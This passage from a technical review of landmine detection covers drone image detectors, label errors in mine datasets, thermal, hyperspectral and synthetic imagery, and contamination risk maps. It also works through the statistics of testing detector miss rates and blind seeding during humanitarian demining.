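A recall of 24% can be enough to reveal a contaminated area. If an area has 20 visible mines and the detector has an independent 24% chance of finding each, it has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one. The detections are probably not independent, because grass or poor light that hides one mine tends to hide its neighbours. Karwandyar describes the method as a first pass to decide whether a place should count as a suspected hazardous area. A detector whose alarms are mostly right suits that purpose.

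An absence of alarms is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a patch of ground contains one visible mine. If a detector that would find the mine 24% of the time reports nothing, the chance falls only to 43%, even if the detector never raises false alarms.

### Label errors and the SULAND_v2 benchmark

Poor results on new ground can also come from errors in the test. Lekhak and colleagues reviewed every image in SULAND, a public dataset with inert or imitation PFM-1s and PMA-2s, another small anti-personnel mine. A ground robot took the 33,771 images, so they show the mines from closer than most drones would. The training images come from Italy and a separate test set from the United States.

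The audit found seven kinds of error:

- visible mines with no box
- boxes that stayed in place after the mine had left the picture
- boxes in the wrong position
- partly hidden mines that had a box in one frame but not in a similar one
- boxes around markers or tags instead of the mine
- images too blurred to label reliably
- swapped codes for the two types of mine in the American images.

The researchers relabelled the whole dataset by hand, then scored the old Italian labels against the new ones, treating the old labels as a detector's output. The old labels had a recall of 51.1% and a precision of 62.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from loosely drawn boxes. But at least 1,038 training images that had counted as empty contained a visible mine, so a model trained on the old labels was learning to treat those mines as background.

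On the Italian test images, YOLOv8 models trained on the new labels had an average mAP of 87.5% against the new labels, but the same detections scored only 43.0% against the old ones. Models trained on the old labels scored 60.4% against the new ones, so the corrections also produced better detectors.

For the American images, most of the error came from the swapped codes. Correcting them raised the average mAP of models trained on the old labels from 10.1% to 35.0%, with no change to the models. In practice the swap would hardly matter, because a PFM-1 reported as a PMA-2 still makes people stop. Missing labels are more dangerous in a test, because overlooking an unlabeled mine is not recorded as a miss, and finding it is recorded as a false alarm.

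With the labels corrected, Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detector configurations from nine families on the Italian images. All of them had a lower mAP@50 on the American images, but some fell much further than others:

| Detector | mAP@50, Italy | mAP@50, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.459 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.883 |
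| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 0.859 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.764 | 0.361 | 0.978 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 0.540 |

YOLOv12-Small had the highest mAP@50 on familiar scenes but missed 60% of the labelled mines in the American images. A buyer who saw only the results on familiar scenes would probably choose it. RF-DETR-Large, a transformer detector, did best on the American images but still missed 32.5% of the mines. D-FINE-XLarge showed the same pattern as Karwandyar's models: 98% of its reports were correct, but it missed nearly two thirds of the mines.

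It is not clear why RF-DETR-Large held up so well. RT-DETR-XLarge is also a transformer and came last, so being a transformer cannot be the whole reason. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family, so size does not explain it either. RF-DETR builds on a network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled images. This may have helped, but the researchers did not test it separately.

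The recall of 0.675 may be too pessimistic in some ways. RF-DETR-Large's mAP of 0.799 implies that it found at least about 80% of the mines at some cut-off, because average precision can hardly exceed the highest recall a detector reaches. A lower cut-off would have found at least 12 more mines in every 100, but also produced more false alarms. The test also counts each appearance of a mine in a video frame separately, and the software may detect a mine in one frame after missing it in the previous one. But the researchers tested only one new location, and real minefields will often differ more from the training images.

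Lekhak and colleagues suggest that teams could use a fast detector to pick out candidates and then a more robust one, or a person, to check them. On new ground, this would repeat the prescreener problem from radar, because the checker never examines the mines that the fast detector missed. After a flight, speed is rarely a good reason to accept this problem. Gallagher and Oughton took one frame every two seconds, which gives 300 images in ten minutes. RF-DETR-Large processes about 22 images a second on a data-centre graphics card, so it would finish in under five minutes even with each image cut into 20 tiles, though a laptop in the field would take longer.

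### Thermal images

Mines and soil warm and cool at different rates, so a thermal camera can reveal a mine whose colour matches the ground. The contrast disappears when the two reach the same temperature, typically once in the morning and once in the evening. Thermal cameras also tend to have far fewer pixels than colour cameras.

Gallagher and Oughton therefore recorded colour and thermal images at the same time and overlaid them in 11 blends, from all colour to all thermal. They flew at four heights, in January and May, and at three times of day. The ground at their Kansas site was −10.9°C after sunrise in January and 34.4°C before sunset in May, so the images cover a wide range of thermal conditions.

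*Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) compared detectors across these blends of colour and thermal imagery. According to Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026), who summarise the results in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, YOLOv11 did best, with an mAP of 86.8%, and the best settings were 10–30% thermal at heights of 5 to 10 metres. They also cite an earlier comparison in which blending helped most at night. A little thermal information therefore seems to help, mostly as an addition to the colour image.

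AMLID covers a single site with fairly uniform soil, so it is unclear how far these results apply to other minefields. All its mines lie on the surface, and it does not include the PFM-1. About 79% of the labels in the test set are for anti-tank mines, which are three to six times larger than anti-personnel mines. The test set has 1,320 images, five for each of 264 combinations of season, time of day, height and blend, which is enough to show broad trends but not to pick the best setting for particular conditions.

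### Hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow bands of colour for each pixel, so software can look for the material of a mine as well as its shape. The matched filter, the standard method mentioned earlier, gives each pixel x the score

(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where s is the known spectrum of the mine, μ is the average spectrum of the background, and Σ describes how the background varies from band to band. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to colours in which the background itself varies a lot.

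If a mine fills only part of a pixel and typical background fills the rest, its average score falls in proportion to the share it fills. A mine half covered by leaves gives about half the full score, as does an uncovered mine that fills only half a pixel because the drone is too high. The method also needs the right spectrum, which faded or dusty paint may no longer match.

In the drone scenes that Lekhak and colleagues tested, this filter had a near-perfect ROC score but very low precision, because mine pixels were so rare. Software can reduce the false alarms by grouping neighbouring pixels and discarding isolated ones, but this can also discard a mine that covers only one or two pixels.

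### Synthetic training images

If detectors fail on new ground because it was missing from their training images, one remedy is to generate images of mines on many kinds of ground. Li and colleagues tested how well artificial images can replace or supplement real ones. They produced the images in three ways: by rendering scenes in the 3D program Blender, by altering real photographs with a generative network, and by applying the same kind of network to the renders. They assembled 16 training sets, trained a YOLOv11 and an RF-DETR model on each, and tested all 32 models on the real AMLID test images.

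Replacing half of the real images with Blender renders or altered photographs lowered mAP by only 1.7% to 2.6%. Replacing them with altered renders lowered it by 17.3% to 19.9%, so altering the renders hurt performance. No mixture of the same size did better than real images alone. Adding all the synthetic images to the full set of real ones raised YOLOv11's mAP from 71.4% to 76.3%, but RF-DETR did best with no synthetic images.

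Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic images can replace up to half of a real training set with negligible loss. This is useful because real images of mines are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. But the altered photographs are made from real ones, so they save less fieldwork than the renders. AMLID also contains many near-duplicates, since neighbouring video frames look alike and each view can appear in 11 blends. A model trained on the remaining real half alone might therefore do nearly as well, and measuring how much the synthetic half contributes requires a comparison with such a model.

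The experiment also does not test the detector on new ground, because the test images come from the same field in Kansas as the real training images. A more useful test would be to render mines on the soil and vegetation of another country and run the detector on real photographs from there. Higher recall on those photographs would be much stronger evidence for synthetic data than a stable mAP in Kansas.

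### Vegetation, burial and replica mines

The recall figures in this section cover only visible mines. Gallagher and Oughton labelled the visible mines in each frame, and Lekhak and colleagues left fully hidden ones unlabelled, so a mine hidden under thick grass does not count as a miss in either dataset. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but the resulting figures overstate the share of a field's mines that a drone would find. If half the mines in a field were visible and a detector found 67.5% of those, it would find about 34% of the total.

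Partial cover also makes detection harder. Baur, Steinberg and colleagues found in 2020 that their detector did worse when soil or plants hid part of a mine. A few blades of grass can break up the outline of the PFM-1's curved wings, its most distinctive feature. Thermal images may help with a partly hidden mine. *PFM-1 Landmine Detection in Vegetation Using Thermal Imaging* (2025) describes a method for this that penalises misses more heavily during training, partly by using the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than F1 does, but no training method helps if no part of the mine shows in the image.

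A flight soon after the mines land, or before plants grow in spring, will probably find more mines than a flight in summer. If a summer flight finds nothing in an area where people have reported mines, the team has learned little about the parts under thick vegetation.

Researchers can't scatter live mines for a test, so they use inert mines or replicas. A 3D-printed PFM-1 costs about a dollar in plastic, according to Red Sky Alliance, so large, varied test fields are cheap to build. But the software may learn to recognize a feature that only the test objects share. The inert mine in Karwandyar's study, for example, has a Cyrillic letter on one wing to mark it as a training item. A detector that relied on the letter would do well in tests with that mine but badly with live mines, which don't have it.

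The results do not show whether this happened. Rock-Torcivia reports scores of 75–80% for the replicas and 60–70% for the inert mine, and mentions the letter and imperfect paint as possible reasons for the difference. But a detector that depended on the letter should have done better on the inert mine. The scores also include recall, and a detector that found at least 60% of both kinds of object could not have had an overall recall of 14–24%. The scores must therefore come from a different test or cut-off, and they are not good evidence that replicas can stand in for real mines.

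A replica that resembles a live mine in one camera's images may not in another's. Paint that matches in a colour photograph can have a different spectrum in the near infrared, where many hyperspectral cameras also measure. An empty casing has less material to heat than one filled with explosive, so it may warm up and cool down faster. Gallagher and Oughton consider the thermal signatures of their inert mines representative. They checked that the mines matched live ones in size, material and surface, but those checks do not cover what is inside the casing.

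## Predicting which areas are contaminated

A mine action authority may have hundreds of square kilometres to choose from when deciding where to send drones and detectors. A contamination risk map can help by dividing the land into cells and giving each an estimated probability of containing explosive ordnance. These estimates come from records and geographic data and require no new sensor readings. Kischelewski and colleagues found only seven studies of such maps among the 100 they reviewed.

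### From records to a ranked map

Armies and armed groups usually lay mines for a reason, such as holding a front line, blocking a road or guarding a coca field. A model can therefore learn from past finds which kinds of places attracted mines. Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *RELand*, a risk-mapping system for Colombia, compiled 70 inputs for each cell of 500 by 500 metres. They fall into three groups:

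- traces of the conflict, such as the distance to the nearest recorded mine incident, to coca crops and to the oil and power lines that guerrillas often attacked
- terrain and land use, including altitude, rainfall, soil, rivers and pasture
- people and infrastructure, such as population, roads, schools and a wealth index.

Most researchers use standard algorithms such as logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting also uses decision trees but adds them one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For *Desk-AId*, a system tested on Afghan data, Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues (2024) also tried a neural network that combines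 each location's inputs with those of its five nearest neighbours.

The output is a score for each cell, which planners can sort into a list or view as a coloured map. Cirillo and colleagues used five colours, from "very low" for scores under 0.1 to "very high" for scores over 0.6. These scores overstate the risk because they trained their models on equal numbers of contaminated and supposedly clean points. In one of their test areas, only 9% of the land was contaminated. If the scores were otherwise accurate, a score of 0.4 there would correspond to a probability of about 6%, and 0.1 to about 1%. The overstatement doesn't change how the cells rank, but it matters to anyone who reads "very low" as "safe".

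### Records exist only where someone looked or was hurt

A blank area on a map of known mines may be clean, or nobody may have checked it. Earlier surveys in Cambodia missed contaminated land that had no roads or settlements at the time, according to the Royal Government of Cambodia's *Request for an extension of the deadline* (2025), submitted under the Mine Ban Treaty. People have since moved onto such land. Counter-IED Report's *Cambodia*, a summary of a Khmer Times article, reports that nearly half of the country's mine accidents over a decade happened outside the identified minefields.

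The government began a new survey in November 2024. Border fighting with Thailand interrupted it, but the known mined area still rose from 424 square kilometres at the end of 2024 to 524 by July 2025, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

A model trained on the older records could have learned to rate remote land as safe. Suppose 10% of cells near villages and 10% of cells in remote forest are contaminated, but people have discovered the mines in 80% of the contaminated village cells and only 10% of the contaminated forest cells. The records then show contamination in 8% of village cells and 1% of forest cells. The model would rate the village cells eight times as dangerous, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the error. Correcting the error requires surveying a sample of the forest, because more records collected in the same way would have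 the same bias.

Researchers also need examples of clean land, which are harder to find than examples of mined land. Cirillo and colleagues had the outlines of 12,098 hazardous areas in Afghanistan but no land confirmed as clean, so they picked points outside the outlines and treated them as clean. They chose some points at random across the country and others 50, 500 or 5,000 metres from a known hazard, where surveyors were more likely to have looked.

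Dulce Rubio and colleagues had better data, from 15 municipalities in the department of Antioquia that had been demined and declared mine-free. But deminers could finish only where it was safe enough to work, and those places may differ from the ones where planners most need predictions. Mine-free labels also go out of date. UNMAS (2025) reports new contamination or incidents in 27 Colombian areas once declared mine-free and in 46 municipalities with no earlier record of the problem. UNMAS attributes this to risk spreading into new territory, so many of the mines may be newly laid, and a map built from older records could not have shown those.

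### Why random test cells flatter a model

As with radar, testing a model on data from right beside its training data overstates its performance. Minefields often extend over several neighbouring cells, which have similar terrain, roads and history. If a minefield covers four cells and a random 80% of all cells are used for training, then for any of the four that ends up in the test data, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data.

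The Afghan results depend heavily on how the model was tested. NEC (2023), the Japanese technology company whose researchers led the Desk-AId work, announced that it could predict where mines were likely to be with about 90% accuracy. Cirillo and colleagues report a similar figure, an F1 score of 0.9 averaged over the two classes, for a test on a random quarter of the data. The clean points in that test came from anywhere in the country, and many were kilometres from the nearest known hazard. The researchers had also taken two points from every hazardous area. If they split the data point by point, then for about three quarters of the contaminated test points, the other point from the same area was in the training set.

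The same model's score fell to between 0.49 and 0.57 when it was tested on clean points within 5 kilometres of a hazard. Guessing would give about 0.5. Training on nearby clean points improved the score, but predictions for a new region remained weak. The best model's area under the ROC curve was 0.64 in a thinly populated region of 360 square kilometres withheld from training. Another model marked 71% of that region as high or very high risk, which would give a survey team little guidance on where to start.

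NEC (2025) has since announced a trial with the Cambodian Mine Action Centre, the national demining operator, on about 1 million square metres of mined land. The predictions had a "match rate" of over 90% with actual mine locations. NEC does not give the share of land that the model marked as dangerous, and the match rate means little without it, because a map that marked the entire area as dangerous would match every location. The inputs included the centre's own records of mine locations, and NEC does not explain how it kept the test locations separate from them.

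The Colombian study used a much more demanding test. Dulce Rubio and colleagues trained on 14 municipalities, tested on the one left out, repeated this for all 15 and averaged the results. They then trained on all 15 and tested on five municipalities in another department, Bolívar. Their model, RELand, is a neural network trained with an extra penalty. Most mines lie near past incidents, so a model can do well by learning little more than this pattern. The penalty pushes RELand to perform equally well on cells where the pattern fails, either because mines were found far from any recorded incident or because an incident led to no further finds.

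| Model | ROC area, Antioquia | Average precision, Antioquia | ROC area, Bolívar | Average precision, Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, distance to nearest past incident only | 0.875 | 18.7% | 0.900 | 13.1% |
| Neural network, all inputs | 0.893 | 27.7% | 0.878 | 3.9% |
| RELand | 0.929 | 29.0% | 0.937 | 10.4% |

Only 1.6% of the cells in Antioquia and about 0.4% of those in Bolívar were contaminated, so every model in the table did far better than chance. Most of that improvement came from the incident records. Models that used only the other inputs, without distance to past incidents, had ROC areas of 0.49 to 0.79 in Antioquia, a range that includes the 0.64 from Afghanistan. In Bolívar, distance alone had a higher average precision than RELand, but results varied so widely between the five municipalities that more data could easily reverse their order.

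RELand did rank contaminated cells higher overall. In Bolívar, the average contaminated cell ranked behind 247 clean cells, or about 62 square kilometres, compared with 322 clean cells when the model used distance alone. This improvement is useful for planning, but teams would still have to survey a lot of clean land first. The model also lacks its best input where there are no incident records.

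A demining charity has tried RELand in two Colombian municipalities. In one of them, residents asked for priority for two areas that the model had also marked as hazardous. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the incident records come partly from civilians' reports.

### Following the pattern of a minefield

Once clearance has begun, the mines already found can help predict where the next ones are. Soldiers often lay mines in rows, and Kischelewski, Guedj and Wahl (2025), in *RestoreAI*, used this to choose which tile of 25 by 25 metres a team should search next. The simplest version works as follows:

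1. Group the mines found so far, linking any that lie within 100 metres of each other.
2. Fit a straight line through each group.
3. Estimate each unsearched tile's probability of containing a mine from its distance to the line and its distance along the line from the centre of the group.
4. If there are several lines, combine their probabilities as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which treats them as independent.

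The model was trained on two regions of an unnamed country, and clearance was simulated in a third, which had 1,260 tiles and 37 mines. The simulated team searched row by row until a pattern appeared, then chose the tile within reach that was most likely to contain a mine. It updated the probabilities after every 25 tiles.

| Mines found | Tiles searched, row by row | Tiles searched, following lines |
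|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 75% | 74% | 44% |
| 90% | 86% | 60% |
| 100% | 95% | 72% |

The gain comes from a single region, and the row-by-row method is a weak baseline. The researchers point out that it does not even skip tiles that lie entirely under a lake. Curved lines did no better than straight ones. A version that included experts' estimates found the first half of the mines slightly sooner but had to search 94% of the tiles to find them all.

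### Ranking land and cancelling it

A model's risk map can be good enough to help planners decide which land to survey first, but still be dangerous to use for deciding which land needs no survey.

Suppose a district has 1,000 cells of 25 hectares each, 16 of them contaminated, and survey teams cover 20 cells a month. A model ranks 14 of the contaminated cells in the top 200 and the other two among the remaining 800.

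If the teams use the scores only as a ranking, they survey the top 200 cells in ten months and the whole district in 50. The 14 contaminated cells in the top 200 wait five months on average, instead of 25 months in random order. The two that the model ranked too low wait about 30 months, five months longer than in random order. Somebody could be hurt in that time, but a team will still survey the land.

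If the authority instead cancels the lowest 800 cells, it saves 40 months of survey work but leaves two contaminated cells, 50 hectares in all, that nobody plans to search. Although 99.75% of the cancelled cells are clean, a wrongly cancelled cell keeps every mine in it, while a detector that misses a mine leaves only that one in the ground. With one mine per contaminated cell and the earlier loss of $1 million per missed mine, cancelling costs an average of $2,500 per cell, so it is worthwhile only if surveying 25 hectares costs more than that. With ten mines per contaminated cell, this threshold rises to $25,000.

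The simulated minefield in RestoreAI has the same problem on a smaller scale. A team that followed the lines and stopped after 60% of the tiles would have left about 32 hectares unsearched, with three or four mines still there. The team could not have relied on past performance to decide when to stop, because finding the last mine required searching between 72% and 94% of the tiles, depending on the version of the model.

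Published accuracy figures often cover the areas a model ranks as most likely to be contaminated, but assessing the risk of missed items requires figures for the areas it ranks lowest. Collins, Fragniere and Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Advancements in Mine Action*, describe a model for Afghanistan that predicts whether survey teams will confirm or cancel an area already recorded as hazardous. Of the highest-scoring tenth of areas, 99.07% were contaminated. This is good evidence for sending clearance teams there first, but it does not show how many contaminated areas had low scores. The model also cannot find contamination outside the areas already reported, and many of Cambodia's accidents happened outside such areas.

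In practice, ranking a cell low can have a similar effect to cancelling it. If the money runs out after the top 200 cells, the rest go unsearched, although they are still recorded as suspected and people may continue to avoid them. The communities at the bottom of the list will often be remote and have few records, so reporting bias can put the same people last every year.

Ranking can also reinforce the bias. If teams survey only high-scoring cells, retraining on their finds cannot correct scores that are too low, just as excavation results cannot correct a detector's misses. Spending part of each year's budget on surveying randomly chosen low-scoring cells would expose such errors, but it would not quickly justify cancelling the land. If teams surveyed 100 of the 800 low-ranked cells and found nothing, up to about 20 of the 800 could still be contaminated, at 95% confidence. Dulce Rubio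 and colleagues intend RELand as one input to a survey, not as a system that declares land safe, and the results so far support limiting it to that role.

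## Testing whether a detector's miss rate is low enough

A detector that finds every item in a test may still miss items in the field, just as a survey team that finds nothing in 100 low-ranked cells cannot conclude that the remaining cells are clean. The test result shows only that the miss rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of items in the test. Testers need hundreds of planted mines to show that a detector is good, although a few are enough to reveal a bad one.

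### What a test without a miss proves

Suppose a detector misses each item with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all n items in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. If the true miss rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one miss.

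| Items in the test, all found | Upper bound on miss rate | Detection rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 748 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A detector that misses one mine in ten would still find all 20 mines in 12% of 20-mine tests. If a detector misses one item during testing, the developer needs 473 items to support 99% detection, instead of the 299 needed with no misses. To support 99.6%, the developer needs 1,185 instead of 748.

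A good detector can also fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a quarter of the 0.4% that the 99.6% goal allows, would miss at least one of 748 items more than half the time. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs either a far better detector than the standard requires or a much larger test that allows a few misses.

### The 99.6% standard and what replaced it

The 99.6% figure dates from the 1990s. The UN issued its first international standards for humanitarian mine clearance in March 1997, according to UNMAS. Trevelyan wrote in June 2000 that the UN and its agencies had adopted 99.6% as their clearance standard and that a redraft was under way.

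One proposal at the time borrowed a limit from factory inspection, which worked out to three devices per 1,000 square metres. Trevelyan pointed out that most Afghan minefields had contained fewer than that before clearance, so they would already have met the limit.

The current definition of cleared land, which Keeley quotes, requires a team to deal with every specified hazard rather than a percentage of them. This is stricter on paper than 99.6%, but no test can confirm it, because the upper bound on the miss rate, 3/n, never reaches zero. In practice, authorities judge whether the operator made "all reasonable effort", which they can check from records and site visits without knowing the miss rate.

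According to GICHD's 2005 study of manual clearance, complete removal is "probably seldom achieved". In a trial it cites, experienced deminers searched for easy targets in neutral soil, free of scrap, but found only 90% of the mines. The trial did not include excavation, which appears to raise the detection rate because a deminer who digs examines more of the ground closely.

### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

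The formula assumes that each item is an independent trial. But items in one field share the same soil, moisture and detector settings, so if one is hard to find, its neighbours often are too. In the American radar trial described earlier, the vehicle made 4,552 passes over 659 threats. If it had detected a threat on every pass, the formula would have put the miss rate below 0.07% if each pass counted as a trial, and below about 0.45% if each threat did.

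A rough correction is to divide the number of items by

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of items at each site and ρ is the correlation between results for two items at the same site. With 300 items spread over ten sites and a correlation of 0.1, the test is worth about 77 independent items, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.9%. Doubling the number of items at each site would raise the 77 only to 87, while doubling the number of sites would raise it to 154.

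The overall miss rate also depends on how deep the testers place the mines. Suppose a detector misses no mines at the surface, 2% of those at 5 centimetres and 40% of those at 10 centimetres. A test with equal numbers at each depth would give a miss rate of 14%. In a field where 80% of the mines are at the surface, 15% at 5 centimetres and 5% at 10 centimetres, the same detector would miss 2.3%. Neither figure is much use to a buyer who doesn't know the mix of depths used to calculate it.

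Finally, a test cannot measure how a detector performs on types of ordnance left out of it. If 2% of the items in a district are of a type absent from the test, and the detector misses half of those, its miss rate there is at least 1%, however well it did in the test. Learned detectors also have trouble finding known types of mine in new places. In one drone study, for example, recall fell from 93% to 24% on newly collected images.

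### Standard trials for metal detectors

Metal detectors at least have a common test procedure, set out in CEN's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), an agreement published by the European Committee for Standardization and known as CWA 14747. It starts with simple measurements of the instrument and ends with something closer to real demining:

1. Testers measure how far away the detector can sense steel balls of different sizes, in air and then in soil.
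2. They bury targets at fixed depths, usually between 0 and 20 centimetres, and mark the positions. An operator sweeps the detector over each one and records whether it sounds.
3. In a blind test, an operator searches a lane without knowing where the targets are, and the testers count hits, misses and false alarms.

The agreement recommends that the blind test use, where possible, the most difficult soil found in the mined area. Testers remove all metal except the targets from the lane but leave magnetic stones, which can set off some detectors. Any metal object counts as a target, so the results apply to mines only to the extent that the test targets resemble the mines' metal parts.

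The CEN agreement covers only hand-held metal detectors, so it offers no blind test for software that reads drone images. Estonia's standards catalogue lists it as withdrawn since March 2016, while Britain's lists it as current.

Gaal (2007), in *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance*, describes four trials of the procedure in Germany and Croatia. In the last, at Benkovac in Croatia in May 2005, four operators each used four detectors in two soils. Every lane contained 15 mines of each of two types, five at each of three depths, so the trial produced 960 readings. But each combination of detector, soil, mine type and depth had only 20 readings, taken over ten buried mines. Even a perfect score would support a detection rate of only 86%, or less after accounting for repeated readings of the same mines.

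The trials also show how much results depend on the operators. Two of the detectors had been tested at Benkovac in July 2003, in the same soils and with some of the same mine types and depths. In 2005, one found significantly more mines than it had in 2003, and the other gave significantly fewer false alarms. Gaal attributes the change entirely to human factors. The operators in 2005 had longer training, shorter hours and a section leader watching them. The 2003 trials had sometimes required more than eight runs a day, compared with one or two in 2005. A hurried test can therefore make a detector look worse than it would be in the field, although operators who know they are being watched may search more carefully than usual.

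The measured miss rate also depends on the scoring rule, which counts an alarm as a hit only if the operator marks a spot close enough to the target. When Gaal widened the permitted distance from 10 to 13 centimetres for one mine type in one soil, the results changed for two of the four detectors.

Someone who knows where the targets are may also give them away, perhaps just by slowing down. Yvinec, summarising the Royal Military Academy's experience of testing mine detectors in Belgium, stresses the importance of double-blind tests, in which the people running the test on the ground do not know the locations either. The academy used one of its test protocols to show that a detector was useless.

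### Splitting results by type, depth and soil

An average miss rate over all depths can hide the failures that matter most. When GICHD's researchers compared manual clearance methods in Mozambique, every mine the deminers missed was 12 centimetres deep. With two of the methods, the deminers searched too fast and their metal detectors were not good enough for the task. With another, they were supposed to excavate the whole area but did not always dig deep enough.

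In Gaal's 2005 trial, one of the detectors, when tested in one soil, found every PMA-2 mine just below the surface and none at 10 centimetres. A single detection rate covering both depths would be too low for the shallow mines and far too high for the deep ones.

A metal-detector handbook from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that accidents have happened because deminers and their supervisors did not understand their detector's limits. It advises users to find out how deep the detector can detect the smallest likely target at the site where they will work.

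Splitting the results by mine type, depth and soil makes the tests much larger. Four mine types, three depths and three soils give 36 combinations. Supporting a 99% detection rate in each would take 10,764 items in total without a miss, and supporting 99.6% would take 26,928. Existing test fields are far smaller. The Oklahoma field that Baur and colleagues laid out has 143 positions, and only nine of them contain submunitions. Finding all nine would demonstrate a detection rate of at least 72% for submunitions, in one soil.

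One way to reduce the number of targets is to fit a curve instead of treating each depth separately. Gaal recommends burying one or two targets at each centimetre of depth. In a simple version of the curve, the probability of detecting a mine at depth h is

Φ((D − h)/σ),

where D is the average maximum depth at which the detector responds to that mine, σ is how much this maximum varies between measurements, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose D is 10 centimetres and σ is 1.5. Detection is then 50% at 10 centimetres, 84% at 8.5, and 99.6% only at 6 centimetres or less. An operator who read "maximum depth 10 centimetres" in a manual could easily overestimate the depth at which the detector is reliable.

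Detection rates are usually lower in blind searches than on this curve, because the operator does not know where to centre the search head. The approach also needs fewer test targets only because it assumes the shape of the curve, and testers will have few results with which to check that assumption where detection is close to 100%.

Gaal also advises leaving out targets that are very easy or almost impossible to detect, because they do not help distinguish between detectors. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but the resulting miss rate excludes the mines most likely to remain in the ground, so it should not be used to judge whether a field is safe.

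### Planting blind seeds during the search

Unlike trials, which take place before the work begins, blind seeds test a team as it searches. At American munitions sites, according to ITRC's *Acquiring Geophysical Data*, staff bury inert munitions or standard metal objects of similar size at random locations, some close to the maximum depth at which the sensor should detect them. Some seeds are also placed in the orientations that give the weakest signal, which for digital mapping usually means horizontally.

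The staff peel back the turf before digging and replace it afterwards so that disturbed ground does not reveal the location. They record the position in a password-protected database. The contractor's quality-control staff hide the locations of their seeds from the search teams. The government or an independent inspector can plant a second set, typically hidden from both the search teams and the contractor's quality-control staff.

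A team should encounter one to three seeds a day with each detection system, and it must find all of them. If the team also classifies buried objects, it must classify all the inspector's seeds as items to dig up. ITRC also requires the signal from a contractor's seed to be at least 75% of the predicted minimum. Measuring signal strength gives more information than recording a hit or miss, because a gradual fall in strength can reveal a fault before the team misses anything.

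When an instrument fails its initial function test, ITRC calls for a root-cause analysis, a correction and another test. The same response makes sense after a missed seed. The sensor may not have passed over the spot, the signal may have been below the threshold, or an analyst may have deleted it, and each fault would affect different parts of the site. Until the team knows the cause, all the ground it has searched since it last found a seed is in doubt.

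Finding every seed is weak evidence of a very low miss rate. At two seeds a day, a team that misses none would find 40 in 20 working days, which puts its miss rate below about 7%. It would need 150 working days without a miss to support 99% detection, and 374 to support 99.6%. Combining several teams' results is faster, but a careless team can then go unnoticed among good ones.

Seeds are much better at catching sudden, serious faults. If a damaged sensor caused a team to miss half of all items, two seeds a day would expose the problem within two days about 94% of the time.

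Planting seeds in a live minefield is harder because the ground is not yet safe. Trevelyan proposed throwing small numbered pieces of metal 5 to 7 metres from a cleared lane, a day or so before the deminers reached that spot. These shallow targets are easy to detect, so any that the deminers miss probably lie in ground they skipped. He calculated that finding all of 200 pieces would give 90% confidence that the deminers had covered 99% of the area. At the 95% confidence level used above, the coverage he could claim falls to 98.5%.

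Shallow targets do not test whether the detector can find a deep mine, so Trevelyan suggested burying another 40 to 50 targets at various depths in ground that deminers had already cleared, and having the deminers search it again. They would get feedback within days, whereas conventional inspections might come weeks or months later.

The 3/n bound also applies to the digs that check a classifier's rejected objects, but it limits the share of rejects that are dangerous, not the share of munitions that the classifier missed. For 200 validation digs that find no munitions, the limit is 1.5%. If a crew has recovered 50 munitions and those 200 digs were sampled from 2,000 rejected objects, up to about 28 of the rejects could still be munitions. The classifier's detection rate could then be as low as 64%, even though none of the digs found a munition. To be 95% sure that no munitions remained,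 the crew would have to dig up 1,900 of the 2,000 rejects.

### Inspecting land after clearance

An inspector can also search part of the land again once the team has finished. GICHD's *A Guide to the International Mine Action Standards 2010* (2009) lists a separate standard on sampling cleared land. But sampling is a poor way to find missed mines because there are usually so few of them.

If k mines remain and inspectors search a random share f of the land, the chance that they find at least one is

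1 − (1 − f × d)ᵏ,

where d is the probability that they detect a mine in the part they search. Trevelyan gives 5% or 10% as the typical share. With a 10% sample and perfect detection, inspectors have only a 10% chance of finding the one mine left in the invented hectare. They would have a 95% chance of finding something only if at least 29 mines remained, which is more than the field had to begin with.

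Perfect detection is also unrealistic. Trevelyan notes that inspectors often use the same method as the original team, or a slight variation on it, so they may well miss the same mine. If d is 50%, the chance of finding the single remaining mine falls to 5%. If the mine is too deep for the detector, d is close to zero and even searching the whole field would not help. Inspectors therefore learn more about missed mines by using a different kind of instrument than by covering more ground with the same one.

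A second search can still reveal careless work if inspectors look for scrap as well as mines, because a field may contain thousands of metal fragments and only a few mines. ITRC's criteria for hand-held detectors include rechecking part of the searched area, and they allow no remaining signals that the team should have marked or dug up. If the team was supposed to remove all detectable metal, the fragments serve as planted test items would, showing whether the team skipped a lane, though not whether it could find plastic mines.

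### Items found in released land

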